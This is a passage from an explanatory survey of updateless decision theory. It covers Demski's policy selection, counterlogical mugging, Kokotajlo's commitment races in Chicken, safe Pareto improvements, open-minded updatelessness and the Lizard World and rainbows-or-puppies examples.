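Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" that offered no insight, though he thought it deserved notice for solving so many problems at once. He mainly complained that it gives no guidance on choosing f. A slower-growing f leaves the agent uncertain about more logical facts, so it pays Omega in wagers on easier digits, but it also takes longer to reach sensible policies. To choose a policy using the prices from stage 50, the agent has to reach stage 2,500 if f is the square root, stage 125,000 if f is the cube root, and a stage above 10^15 if f is log₂ n.

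Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and commit as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the first prices would not be good enough for the agent to recognise a mugging. Christiano thought policy selection was close to Dai's UDT2, the proposal from which Slepnev had borrowed in 2013. Demski replied that policy selection has a precise definition and is only "mostly updateless", to a degree that f controls.

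In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* (February 2018), Demski asked how many primality tests an agent should run before deciding on a bet about a large number. Suppose Omega pays $10,000 if a hundred-digit number N is prime, but only to agents that would pay $100 if it is not. Each small factor the agent rules out makes N more likely to be prime, so the value of paying depends on how many factors it has checked.

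| What the prior contains about N | Probability that N is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its length | 1/230 | −$56 |
| It is odd | 1/115 | −$12 |
| It is odd and not divisible by 3 | 1/77 | +$31 |
| A full test, showing that N is not prime | 0 | −$100 |

An agent that ran no checks would refuse to pay, one that ran two would pay, and one that ran all of them would refuse. Demski saw no line between being too updateless and not updateless enough.

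Demski distinguished two kinds of case. In Agent Simulates Predictor, deciding from an earlier state makes the agent richer in its actual situation, which he called "all-upside". In the counterlogical mugging, the gain goes to a possible self the agent no longer believes in, and the size of the gain depends on the prior. He called this "mixed-upside" and suspected that it calls for a messier compromise. An agent might therefore use one method with strong guarantees for all-upside cases and something like policy selection for the rest, though he didn't know how to fit the first method to a logical inductor.

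A reader of the post tried to analyze the mugging using proofs instead of prices. Here the agent searches short proofs about what each choice would yield, Omega searches medium-length proofs, and determining the digit's parity takes a long proof. The agent finds a short proof that paying yields a total of $9,900 over the two parities. Refusing could look better only if Omega had a medium-length proof that the agent pays on an even digit. Together with the agent's refusal, that would give a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. No such proof exists, so the agent pays.

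But the agent does this without being able to work out what refusing would have yielded. That would require knowing that the digit has no medium-length proof, which an agent limited to short proofs can't establish. Another reader suggested that an inductor could guess from experience that a digit is hard to compute. The agent could then estimate what each option would yield, though it would still have to decide how much experience to gather before choosing.

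Others tried to decide which logical facts belong in the prior by considering how Omega behaves. Suppose Omega offers $100 if the second prime number is 4, provided the agent would pay $1 if it isn't. One reader argued that the agent should ask how Omega chose this statement, rather than pretend to be unsure that the second prime is 3. If Omega's process is as likely to produce true statements as false ones, an agent that always pays does well on average, even if this statement is absurd. If Omega searches for false statements, the agent should refuse. The agent is then uncertain about Omega's behavior rather than about arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 can stay in its prior. This approach doesn't help an agent whose prior already includes the fact that Omega will ask about this statement.

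### Adding another level

In a later comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked why not repeat the method. The agent would use the prices of stage f(f(n)) to choose how to use those of stage f(n), and use those to choose how to use the prices of stage n. If f is the square root and n = 1,000,000, stage 32 would guide the use of stage 1,000, which would guide the final decision. If the prices first reflect the digit at stage 500, the agent at stage 32 can order its successor to pay Omega regardless.

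Martín Soto replied that extra levels give an agent more protection against learning too much, but also put an earlier, less informed stage in charge. Stage 32 may not understand the wager. He thought no general rule could remove this conflict, because a designer could know exactly which facts to leave open only by luck or by having already thought about all of them. Demski thought f should reflect people's intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. An AI system that is too updateless could give up control to beings that people don't regard as existing, and one that learns too much before deciding could miss chances to cooperate.

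Some mistakes persist at every level. In a problem called Troll Bridge, the agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose that by the early stage the inductor has found a proof that crossing yields 0. The agent then uses that stage to choose a policy that avoids the bridge, so it crosses only as an experiment, and crossing does yield 0. The existence of a proof would therefore make its conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, which is also used to show that two FairBots cooperate, the agent can then prove that crossing yields 0, so it stays where it is and gets 5. As long as f(n) keeps growing, it eventually reaches a stage at which the inductor has found this proof. Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski said that he had not checked it in detail.

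Policy selection also gives less reflective stability than Demski wanted. He thought the agent would probably not want to replace its policy with another that runs equally fast, since the policy could look up what the alternative would do and copy it. But he acknowledged at the end of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that this works because the agent has locked in its policy at stage f(n). He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still endorse its own way of deciding. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, later sketched conditions under which some updateless agents keep their properties over time.

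### What an agent can safely learn first

By May 2018 some decision theorists doubted that an agent needed to be ignorant of the digit. An agent that knows the true digit can notice when Omega is testing it with a false one, and can promise to pay only in those tests. To prevent this, Omega would have to alter every calculation in the agent that bears on the digit. An inductor's traders may use familiar formulas, random sampling or encrypted programs whose purpose nobody can read, so Omega would have to change a large part of mathematics. If it changed only the calculations it could find, it would reward an inductor with obscure traders but not one with transparent traders, even if both behaved identically in the real world. Critics took this as a sign that the problem was unfair.

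One reply to these doubts is a wager that involves no false arithmetic. Before anyone can compute the digit, Omega estimates the probability q that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Everyone then computes the digit. If it is odd, Omega asks for the $1. If it is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability q. Before the calculation, an agent certain to pay expects 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, and one certain to refuse expects $0. The objection about tampering therefore doesn't remove the reason to decide from an earlier state of knowledge, which in this version is the state when Omega makes its estimate.

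The same critics pointed out that ignorance can cost an agent money. Suppose Omega asks an agent for $1 if a hidden bit is 0. If the bit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid had the bit been 0. Before choosing a policy, the agent may look at a second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the hidden bit 75% of the time. An agent that always pays earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents on average. An agent that chooses to pay only when the second bit is 1 earns an average of 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 in that half of the cases and nothing otherwise, for an overall average of 62.5 cents.

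Looking helps here because Omega changes only the hidden bit when it imagines the agent in the other situation. If Omega also set the second bit to 0 whenever it imagined the hidden bit as 0, an agent that paid only on seeing a 1 would never earn the reward. It would still pay $1 in one case out of eight, losing 12.5 cents on average. The example suggests that a prior should include whatever the predictor will hold fixed and leave open whatever it will vary. This rule is more informative than a number of stages, but the agent must know how Omega reasons to use it, and another predictor might hold different facts fixed.

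### Agents with different early stages

Demski returned to policy selection in June 2019 with *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, which argues that the problem is more basic than the choice of f. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is supposed to avoid updating, but thinking longer is itself a kind of updating. An agent at an early stage could choose the policy of waiting until it had thought more, but only if its early prices correctly reflected how unreliable they were. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early prices, so it doesn't guarantee that they would reflect this.

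A second difficulty arises when several agents decide this way. Demski compares an early state of knowledge to the veil of ignorance in moral philosophy, where people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. One agent can use an early state of knowledge to coordinate with its later selves because they all share its prior. Two agents have no reason to expect their early states to match, and neither can check the other's without using knowledge that its own early state excludes.

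Ada and Ben, the two agents with a deal over a digit of pi, could fail in this way even if they used the same f. Suppose both use the cube root, and the prices reflect the digit from stage 500 onward. Ada's computer reaches stage 1,000,000 and Ben's reaches stage 1,000,000,000. Ada then chooses her policy at stage 100, when the digit is still uncertain, while Ben chooses his at stage 1,000, when the prices already reflect it. The exchange breaks down, as it did when their programmers gave them different priors.

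Demski concluded that agents need experience of one another to coordinate. Even FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, can be seen as learning from a series of imagined rounds. Such a proof then means that the opponent has cooperated in every round so far, and FairBot cooperates until the opponent first defects. Demski offered this as an intuition rather than an argument. It would explain why agents that choose their policies before learning anything about each other do badly. But repeated play also has many stable outcomes, some of them bad, and he had no method for reaching only the good ones.

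One reader replied that no strategy can be best in a multiplayer game, because the best choice depends on who the other players are. Demski answered that he wanted a satisfactory way of reasoning about games, which need not produce a best strategy. Another reader thought an agent should use its extra computing power to find better decision theories before relying on any particular one, but acknowledged that an agent that thinks for longer may become too hard to predict for others to cooperate with it.

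Demski still thought it worthwhile to be updateless about ordinary observations, but being updateless about logical facts no longer seemed to him to make sense. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently and doubted that there was a clean division between them. One way out, he suggested, was that an agent might learn to be updateless. Its designers would specify a way of learning, rather than a fixed prior, that led it to handle the problems updateless decision theory gets right. If agents built their veils of ignorance from what they had learned, the veils might also match more often, although Demski was unsure whether this would help the agents coordinate.

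## From 2019: commitments made before the facts are known

Demski concluded in June 2019 that two agents have no reason to expect their early states of knowledge to match. Two months later, Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) described how much harm such a mismatch can do when the agents' interests conflict. Its main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose Ada and Ben play with these payoffs.

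| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ada swerves | 2 each | Ada 1, Ben 3 |
| Ada goes straight | Ada 3, Ben 1 | −10 each |

If Ada throws her steering wheel out of the window where Ben can see it, he swerves, because he gets 1 for swerving and −10 for crashing. Ada gains by having fewer options, an effect Thomas Schelling analyzed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). But if both throw out their wheels before either has looked at the other, they crash.

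If Ben can predict what Ada's code will do, the instruction "go straight, whatever Ben does" has the same effect as throwing away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo stresses that moving first in this sense has little to do with clock time. Ada moves first if she fixes her policy before working out Ben's, and Ben works out hers before fixing his own. She could run a century after him and still move first, as long as he predicts her.

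If Ben is a deterministic program, his response to each possible opponent is a logical fact, and Ada learns it by computing, as she would learn a digit of pi. Suppose her prior contains the fact that Ben goes straight whatever she does. Her best policy under that prior is to swerve, which earns her 1. If her prior instead leaves his policy open but includes the fact that he will work out hers and respond to it, her best policy is to go straight, and she expects 3. An agent in Agent Simulates Predictor also does better by leaving a fact it could have derived out of its prior, but only one side can do this in that problem, while in Chicken Ben can do it too.

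Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on these questions, argued that programs can race to commit even though each one's code already determines its decision, because neither knows its own decision until it has finished deliberating. Until then, a program may believe that being stubborn makes the other more likely to yield. An agent that thought the other's choice was independent of its own would have no reason to hurry.

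Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Real agents aren't logically omniscient, so they have to decide how much to work out before committing. Agents do better as a group if they all learn more first, but each can gain by committing earlier, when it knows less. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that he'd had no way to bind himself to it.

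A reader pointed out that throwing away the wheel achieves nothing if the other driver is wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is also a commitment, since a blindfolded driver has to act on what they already believed.

### The cost of responding to what one learns

In February 2024, Soto argued that every agent faces this kind of trade-off for every fact it could learn. Knowing a fact helps the agent choose well, but letting its actions depend on the fact can give other agents a way to control it. A driver who always checks whether the other driver has thrown away their steering wheel, and swerves if so, will never crash, but a driver who can predict this has a reason to throw theirs away.

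An agent would face no trade-off if it knew in advance where each fact would help and where it would hurt. In Soto's example, an agent expects to need a certain digit of pi only if a quiz-show host asks for it, so it can plan to compute the digit for the host and ignore it everywhere else. Usually, though, an agent doesn't know which situations it will face, or even which facts it is about to discover.

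Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because the same problem arises in that second decision. Suppose Ada learns that Ben is committed to going straight and then considers whether to use this knowledge. If she compares the payoffs, 1 for swerving and −10 for going straight, she uses it and swerves, and Ben profits from having foreseen this. If she ignores what she has learned about Ben when deciding, she is following her prior. Soto concludes that no rule can separate safe facts from harmful ones for every agent, because which facts are harmful depends on how other agents reason.

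Soto's argument does not rule out rules of thumb that work in most real situations. He thinks that most deliberation is probably safe, and that agents might notice areas of thought in which learning rarely leaves them worse off. But he sees no guarantee that they would notice this before making a rash commitment.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant. It can learn anything and use what it learns wherever its policy calls for it. Information could harm it only if another agent punished it for knowing something, and that agent would lose by doing so. Soto agreed that updateless agents learn, and that one could adopt a policy of swerving whenever the other driver can't. But he was concerned that the agent has to use its prior to choose between this policy and going straight, and agents with different priors will choose differently.

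Suppose Ada assigns probability r to Ben working out her policy and responding to it, and probability 1 − r to Ben having already committed to going straight. Suppose also that if the two drivers respond to each other, both swerve.

| Ada's policy | Ben responds | Ben is fixed on going straight | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 3 | −10 | 13r − 10 |
| Respond to Ben | 2 | 1 | r + 1 |

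Going straight is better if r is above 11/12, or about 92%. If Ada puts r at 95%, she expects 2.35 from going straight and 1.95 from responding, so she goes straight. If Ben is equally confident that Ada will respond, he goes straight too, and each gets −10. If he were only 80% confident, he would respond, and Ada would get 3 and Ben 1. In both cases, each agent follows the best policy according to its own prior.

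Accurate priors would prevent most of these crashes. If all drivers knew what share of other drivers respond, that share could settle at 11/12, where both policies do equally well, and only one meeting in 144 would end in a crash. Soto doubts that even very capable agents would reach such agreement. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself, and he thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy. He gave a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent agents would converge on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

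He was also unsure which kind of agent would survive longer. A gambler who stakes everything on every favorable bet soon goes broke, and agents that always go straight may destroy themselves in the same way. But agents that always yield may lose most of what they have to agents that don't.

### Refusing unfair demands

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only among agents that give in to anyone who seems committed. Suppose he and another player can share $10 if they agree on a division, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so gains nothing by asking for more than half. Yudkowsky gets about 67 cents less on average than if he always accepted the $4. Ada could do the same in Chicken by going straight against a committed Ben with a probability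 just above 1/13. That reduces his expected payoff from 3 to just below the 2 he would have had if both had swerved, and reduces hers from 1 to about 0.15.

This deters Ben only if he takes Ada's response into account when he fixes his policy. Soto added that Ben could apply the same tactic to ideas of fairness, punishing Ada more the further hers is from his, which would give her a reason to adopt his. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently capable agents would refuse to reward such escalation, so nobody would gain by attempting it. Soto accepted that an agent could behave this way, but saw no reason to expect most agents to, since the refusal relies on a particular idea of fairness.

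Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic difficulty he couldn't resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

An older objection to refusing comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In 1984, he imagined a man whose companion on a desert island has enslaved him by threatening to blow them both up. The man could free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and Parfit thought it would be rational to do so. But if the companion forgets about the change and threatens him again over a coconut, Parfit thought it would be irrational to refuse and be blown up. People who think an agent should wish to be the kind that pays Omega, but should not actually pay, make the same distinction.

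*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't need to hurry. Each can think about its own commitment for as long as it likes, and avoid working out what the other has committed to until it has finished. To keep small mismatches from causing disasters, the post proposes punishments that grow with the size of the mismatch.

In its example, two agents divide a pie, and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with a share x, then

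x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x),

so x = 47. The agents together lose 6% of the pie because their demands overlapped by 2%. By the same rule, two demands of 60% would leave each agent with only 20%, and two demands of two thirds would leave nothing. The second part of the punishment is there to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30%, and would still keep 49% if it met someone who asked for 51%.

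The post's author found a possible flaw within days. An agent could improve its own results by yielding to any opponent that became immovable without knowing the agent would make this exception. The exception gives no one a reason to become immovable, because anyone who knows about it doesn't qualify. But if agents make such exceptions, opponents that commit in ignorance win again. A reader had already argued that refusing to yield to an immovable opponent punishes its earlier decision to become immovable. The author thought this argument might survive the flaw if the earlier decision-maker could at least roughly anticipate the refusal. The outcome would then again depend on what the opponent knew when it committed.

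### Agreeing on a rule, or making conflict cheaper

One of Soto's readers suggested that updateless agents could choose a joint policy by using an agreed rule to score the options. Soto answers such proposals by pointing out that the agents may disagree about the rule. Kokotajlo had already described two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies and only later discover that they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have got.

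For example, suppose Ada and Ben are dividing $100, but Ada has no use for more than $60. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Ada gets $37.50 and Ben $62.50, because each amount is 62.5% of that person's maximum. If each insists on the rule that favors them, their demands add up to $112.50. Both rules are respectable, and Ada and Ben can't settle which to use by doing more arithmetic.

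A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested committing only to a procedure. When two agents meet, they would first agree on a description of the world and then apply one of the accepted rules to it. They could learn as many facts as they liked beforehand and would only have to choose the rules early. Kokotajlo thought this might be reasonable, but he wanted stronger evidence that it was safe, because other commitments that had seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

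Agents can also commit to actions that depend on each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes how such conditional commitments can make mutual cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agents have to reveal their commitments or their source code, which may be impractical. One of Kokotajlo's readers thought that conditions would also protect an agent that commits in ignorance, because it could add "unless I learn such-and-such". Kokotajlo replied that finding the right exceptions takes thought. While looking for them, the agent might discover an opponent that will threaten it regardless, and give in by making an exception for that opponent.

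Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London have tried to reduce the damage when agents fail to agree by using safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In Chicken, for example, Ada's and Ben's programs might include a clause that makes both cars brake if they would otherwise crash, so that each player loses 1 instead of 10. If only one car goes straight, the clause has no effect.

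*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players that submit programs able to read each other's code and renegotiate. It shows that players who choose optimally by their own beliefs are each guaranteed a minimum payoff, without having to coordinate on a particular Pareto improvement. The guarantee is useful for updateless agents with different priors because it doesn't require their beliefs to match.

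The braking clause is safe only if the programs otherwise choose as they would have if a crash still meant a loss of 10. If they take the smaller loss into account, going straight is worth 4r − 1 instead of 13r − 10, and becomes the better policy once r exceeds two thirds. Some drivers who would have responded to their opponents would then go straight. DiGiovanni (2026) holds in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that safe Pareto improvements can make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness. DiGiovanni also warns that agents may not adopt them, since some may already have made incompatible commitments.

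Finding a suitable change can also take a lot of computation. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) analyze, in three settings, how hard it is to determine whether safe Pareto improvements exist. They give efficient algorithms for some cases and prove that others are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. An agent under pressure to commit early may therefore have to commit before it knows whether a safe improvement is available.

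### Limited agreements between agents who know different facts

Vladimir Nesov suggested that agents could make many limited agreements, each binding only the agents that take part in it, instead of choosing a single policy for everything from a single prior. An agent would decide what to do by combining the agreements relevant to its situation.

He illustrates this with three agents and the 100th digit of pi. One has computed the digit and knows it is odd. Another is hypothetical and "knows" it is even. The third has not computed it. The first agent has no reason to negotiate with the second, because it knows the second can't exist. But the third can't rule out either of the others, so it considers both. Since the first agent has reason to consider the third, it takes the second into account through what the third believes about it.

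Suppose Omega bases a counterlogical mugging on this digit and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. To the agent that hasn't computed the digit, agreeing to pay is worth $4,950, as in the earlier wagers. The agent that knows the digit is odd pays the $100 if it has joined this agreement. It can still use its knowledge of the digit in an ordinary bet, because the agreement covers only Omega's wager. It doesn't have to choose one set of logical facts to ignore in every decision.

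This works only if the agent that knows the digit has a reason to honor an agreement that now only costs it money. The prospect of future trade with the uninformed agent could be reason enough, if that agent actually exists. If the uninformed agent is only its own earlier self, the informed agent has no more reason to pay than it had in the original wager.

The agents also have to agree on what the uninformed agent knows. If one imagines an agent that has computed the first 99 digits of pi, and another imagines an agent that has never heard of pi, they may arrive at different terms. The agents therefore have to decide again, for each agreement, which logical facts belong in the prior. This should be easier than deciding in general, because only the facts relevant to one wager matter.

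Agreements can also conflict. One might require an agent to pay Omega, while another, made with No-mega in mind, requires it to refuse. The agent would need a way to decide between them, and agents might race to settle the terms before others could object. Nesov did not describe how to negotiate the agreements or resolve such conflicts.

Less powerful partners would also have to be able to follow the agent's reasoning. A comment in a related discussion suggests that the agent could choose its policy by a simple calculation, as in policy selection, and then apply that policy to everything it knows. Its partners would need to reproduce only the simple calculation.

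### Would such situations be common?

One of Soto's readers preferred to avoid the problem by making the agent updateless about observations but not about computations, like Dai's original agent. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It refuses to pay in counterlogical mugging, but the reader didn't expect that wager to come up often. Soto agreed that the wager would be rare, but thought that bargaining between agents that can predict each other often has the same structure. The reader replied that bargaining looked more like a case where being updateless about logic leads to terrible decisions. Chicken gives some support to both views, since a driver who refuses to swerve gets 3 if the other swerves, but both get −10 if neither does.

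Soto also questioned whether observations can be sharply separated from computations. The reader thought they could be, for any agent with a defined channel for receiving observations. But a logical fact can arrive through that channel too, for example when the agent reads a digit of pi from another computer's screen. The agent would then treat the digit differently depending on which machine had computed it. Even if the distinction were clear, an agent that updates on every computation would give in to opponents that don't.

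Others doubt that commitments matter much. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that an agent can extract from another only as much as it can threaten to destroy, so strength usually matters more than bargaining skill. Another noted that early commitments help only against opponents that can predict the agent better than chance, and that an agent can make itself hard to predict by using random numbers.

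Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replied that AI systems could change their own code to bind themselves more firmly than people can, and could more easily prove that they had done so. He later became somewhat more hopeful, because human societies have developed norms that make bullying unprofitable. An agent that expects to meet many opponents who refuse to yield has less reason to commit to going straight. In the example above, it would have to be more than 92% sure that its opponent would respond before committing was worthwhile.

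Early commitments can also benefit everyone involved. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future, so parties who wait until they know more lose the chance to make them. Dai's exchange between the paperclip maker and the staple maker is an extreme case. If the parties can meet while they are still uncertain, they can sign an ordinary contract. They need a logical prior only if they first meet after one of them has worked out the answer.

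## From 2023: letting an agent revise its prior

An agent that commits early may later think of something that would have changed its plan. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that an updateless agent should then rebuild its prior.

Being unaware of a possibility is different from being uncertain about it. An uncertain agent gives the possibility some probability, but an unaware agent has never considered it. Updating on evidence can't make an agent aware of a new possibility, because it only shifts probability between those the agent has already considered. An agent that has thought only of X and Y gives "X or Y" a probability of 1 and will continue to do so whatever it observes, even if the truth is a third possibility, Z.

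A closed-minded updateless agent that thinks of Z keeps its old plan. That plan may be bad, or impossible to follow because a newly discovered rule forbids the next move. An open-minded agent instead takes two steps.

1. It works out what prior it should have had at the outset, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now.
2. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it finds the one that is best by this new prior, and follows it.

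The new prior includes the possibilities the agent has thought of since the outset, but not the observations it has made.

### A predictor that never swerves

Suppose Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first but knows her whole policy. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor makes its best reply to her policy, so it swerves if she would go straight whatever it did. A "crazy" predictor, as Macé and colleagues call it, always goes straight. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

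| Alice's policy if the predictor goes straight | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Going straight is better if p is below 1/10. Alice has considered only normal predictors, so she plans to go straight and expects the predictor to swerve. Instead the predictor drives straight at her, and she realizes that it may be crazy. If she decides that she should have given the two types equal probability, going straight was worth −5, so she swerves. If she decides that p should have been 5%, going straight was worth −0.5, so she keeps going despite the oncoming car. An updating agent would swerve in both cases.

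A normal predictor can exploit Alice if she settles on equal probabilities. It knows that she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which an agent doesn't revise its policy if doing so would let an opponent exploit it like this. Alice then never swerves, but she crashes into every crazy predictor, and her expected result at equal probabilities falls from −1 to −5. Macé and colleagues prefer the first rule, accepting that an agent that follows it can sometimes be exploited. In the discussion of their proposal, its defenders added that Alice would also have swerved, and normal predictors would have profited, if she had known about crazy predictors from the start.

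Kokotajlo replied that this does not eliminate commitment races. An agent could commit to strange behavior that nobody had thought of, so that others would add it to their priors and give way. The defenders answered that opponents have a reason to reveal only possibilities that the agent would have wanted to know about from the start. This gives the agent some protection against being misled, but it doesn't stop opponents from racing to create such possibilities.

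The proposal also needs a way to set the new prior. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. If Alice assigned 75% and 25% to two types of predictor, and then assigns 20% to a third type, the first two fall to 60% and 20%. But the rule doesn't determine the third type's 20%, and whether Alice swerves depends on a probability of that kind. Some philosophers also reject the fixed ratios, because discovering a new possibility can be evidence for one old possibility over another.

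Logical facts make this harder. Suppose Omega offers a wager on a mathematical statement the agent has never considered, and shows the agent a proof at the same time. The open-minded agent should use the probability it would have given the statement if it had been aware of the statement but had not seen the proof. A defender of the proposal agreed that nobody knows how to assign such a probability, but considered this a problem for every decision theory that relies on a logical prior.

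### Paying every week for the same digit

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that a fixed prior can prevent an updateless agent from learning even when it has thought of every relevant possibility. In the example, Omega repeats a counterlogical mugging every week, asking for $100 each time and always using the same digit of pi. If the digit had been different, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week it predicted the agent would pay.

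Paying is worth $4,950 every week under the agent's prior, so an updateless agent pays for ever. After 50 years it has paid $260,000 for the sake of a world that contradicts arithmetic. Demski assumes that the agent can afford this, values every dollar equally and discounts the future so that the totals are finite. He suspects that many people who would gladly pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

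That feeling is weak evidence that paying is wrong. Readers pointed out that the repeated wager is much like a single larger wager paid in installments, and that one was happy to pay for 50 years. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already agree with him, and thought a second example was stronger.

### Lizard World

Decision theorists usually assume that an agent's prior matches the probabilities in the problem they describe. A real agent would have to learn that it was facing Omega, so its prior would have to include many possible worlds. The standard verdict that an updateless agent pays therefore assumes that nothing else in that prior affects the decision.

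Demski imagines a prior that gives probability 1/2 to Earth, where Omega offers its wager, and 1/2 to Lizard World, where lizards reward any agent whose policy is to behave on Earth as an updating agent would. If the reward is R dollars, a policy of paying Omega gains an expected 0.5 × 4,950 dollars and gives up 0.5 × R, so the agent should refuse to pay if R is above $4,950. It still refuses after seeing that it is on Earth and there are no lizards. Even if Lizard World had a prior probability of one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would have the same effect.

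A logical prior is especially exposed to this problem, because the impossible worlds it includes may contain rewards as odd as the lizards'.

One reader objected that updating agents have a similar problem. An agent might believe that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward it after death for not eating apples, and no observation on Earth would count against this. Demski agreed, but thought updateless agents are worse off because they have both problems. An updating agent can at least dismiss Lizard World once it knows it is on Earth.

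Another reader expected the effects of these imaginary worlds to cancel out, because for every world that rewards a behavior, another may punish it. Demski admitted that he had overstated how certain such worlds were to prevent learning. He still doubted that the effects would cancel exactly, and expected that with a broad prior, imaginary worlds would in many situations influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world.

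### Two conditions on learning

Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ its beliefs after updating on everything it has learned by time n. Demski states two conditions an agent might meet.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent follows updateless decision theory with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases without limit.

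Suppose Omega first appears in week 8, announces that the digit is even, and asks for $100 every week from then on. The digit's value is settled in P₈ but not in P₇. Under Eventual Learning, the agent pays until f(t) reaches 8.

| f(t), rounded down | Weeks in which the agent pays | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ t | 8 to 255 | $24,800 |
| Square root of t | 8 to 63 | $5,600 |
| t | None | $0 |

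No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT here, because P₀ recommends paying forever, P₈ recommends refusing forever, and an agent cannot eventually follow both. Learning-UDT therefore restricts priors, since it requires P₀ and all later beliefs to eventually agree on what to do. Eventual Learning lets the agent abandon P₀.

If Omega used a new digit each week, an agent with a slow-growing f could keep paying, because that week's digit would not yet be in P_f(t). Demski wants this result, but neither condition sets the speed of learning. Eventual Learning requires that every logical fact the agent derives eventually enter its prior. An agent with f(t) = t satisfies this condition and never pays. Choosing f, like policy selection, requires judging how long the agent should treat a logical fact as uncertain.

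Demski considers the objection that an agent with the prior P₀ would not want to become one that stops paying. It estimates that each refusal costs it $4,950, so it would rewrite itself to pay forever. He replies that this gives the agent a good reason only if P₀ is a good prior. In a thought experiment the prior is right by stipulation, but people who want to build an updateless agent have to find a prior for it, and may be unsure which one they endorse. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show what an updateless agent may fail to do, without claiming that rationality requires it. He leaves open whether some rich prior could satisfy both conditions.

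One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested that an agent keep a fixed prior about physics but learn about logic in the ordinary way. Such an agent would keep paying Omega in a weekly wager on a single coin toss, but would eventually stop if the wager was on a digit. The commenter believed that a formal criterion for this kind of learning implies something like Eventual Learning, but had not proved it.

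### Values that extend to other worlds

Vladimir Slepnev doubted that an agent needs to revise its prior in order to learn. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. An updateless agent can handle this without changing its prior. It chooses the policy of running the computation and opening the envelope with the $100. If it has no time for the computation, it opens neither.

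Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes a case where this stops working. A superintelligent machine must learn whether people value rainbows or puppies, and its prior gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The machine will be able to tell which hypothesis is true within seconds of starting.

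| Policy | Only the machine's own world counts | Both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they do not value | 0 | 95 |

Slepnev is right about the first column, where the machine follows the evidence and scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows scores only 50 there, because rainbows are worthless in the world where people value puppies.

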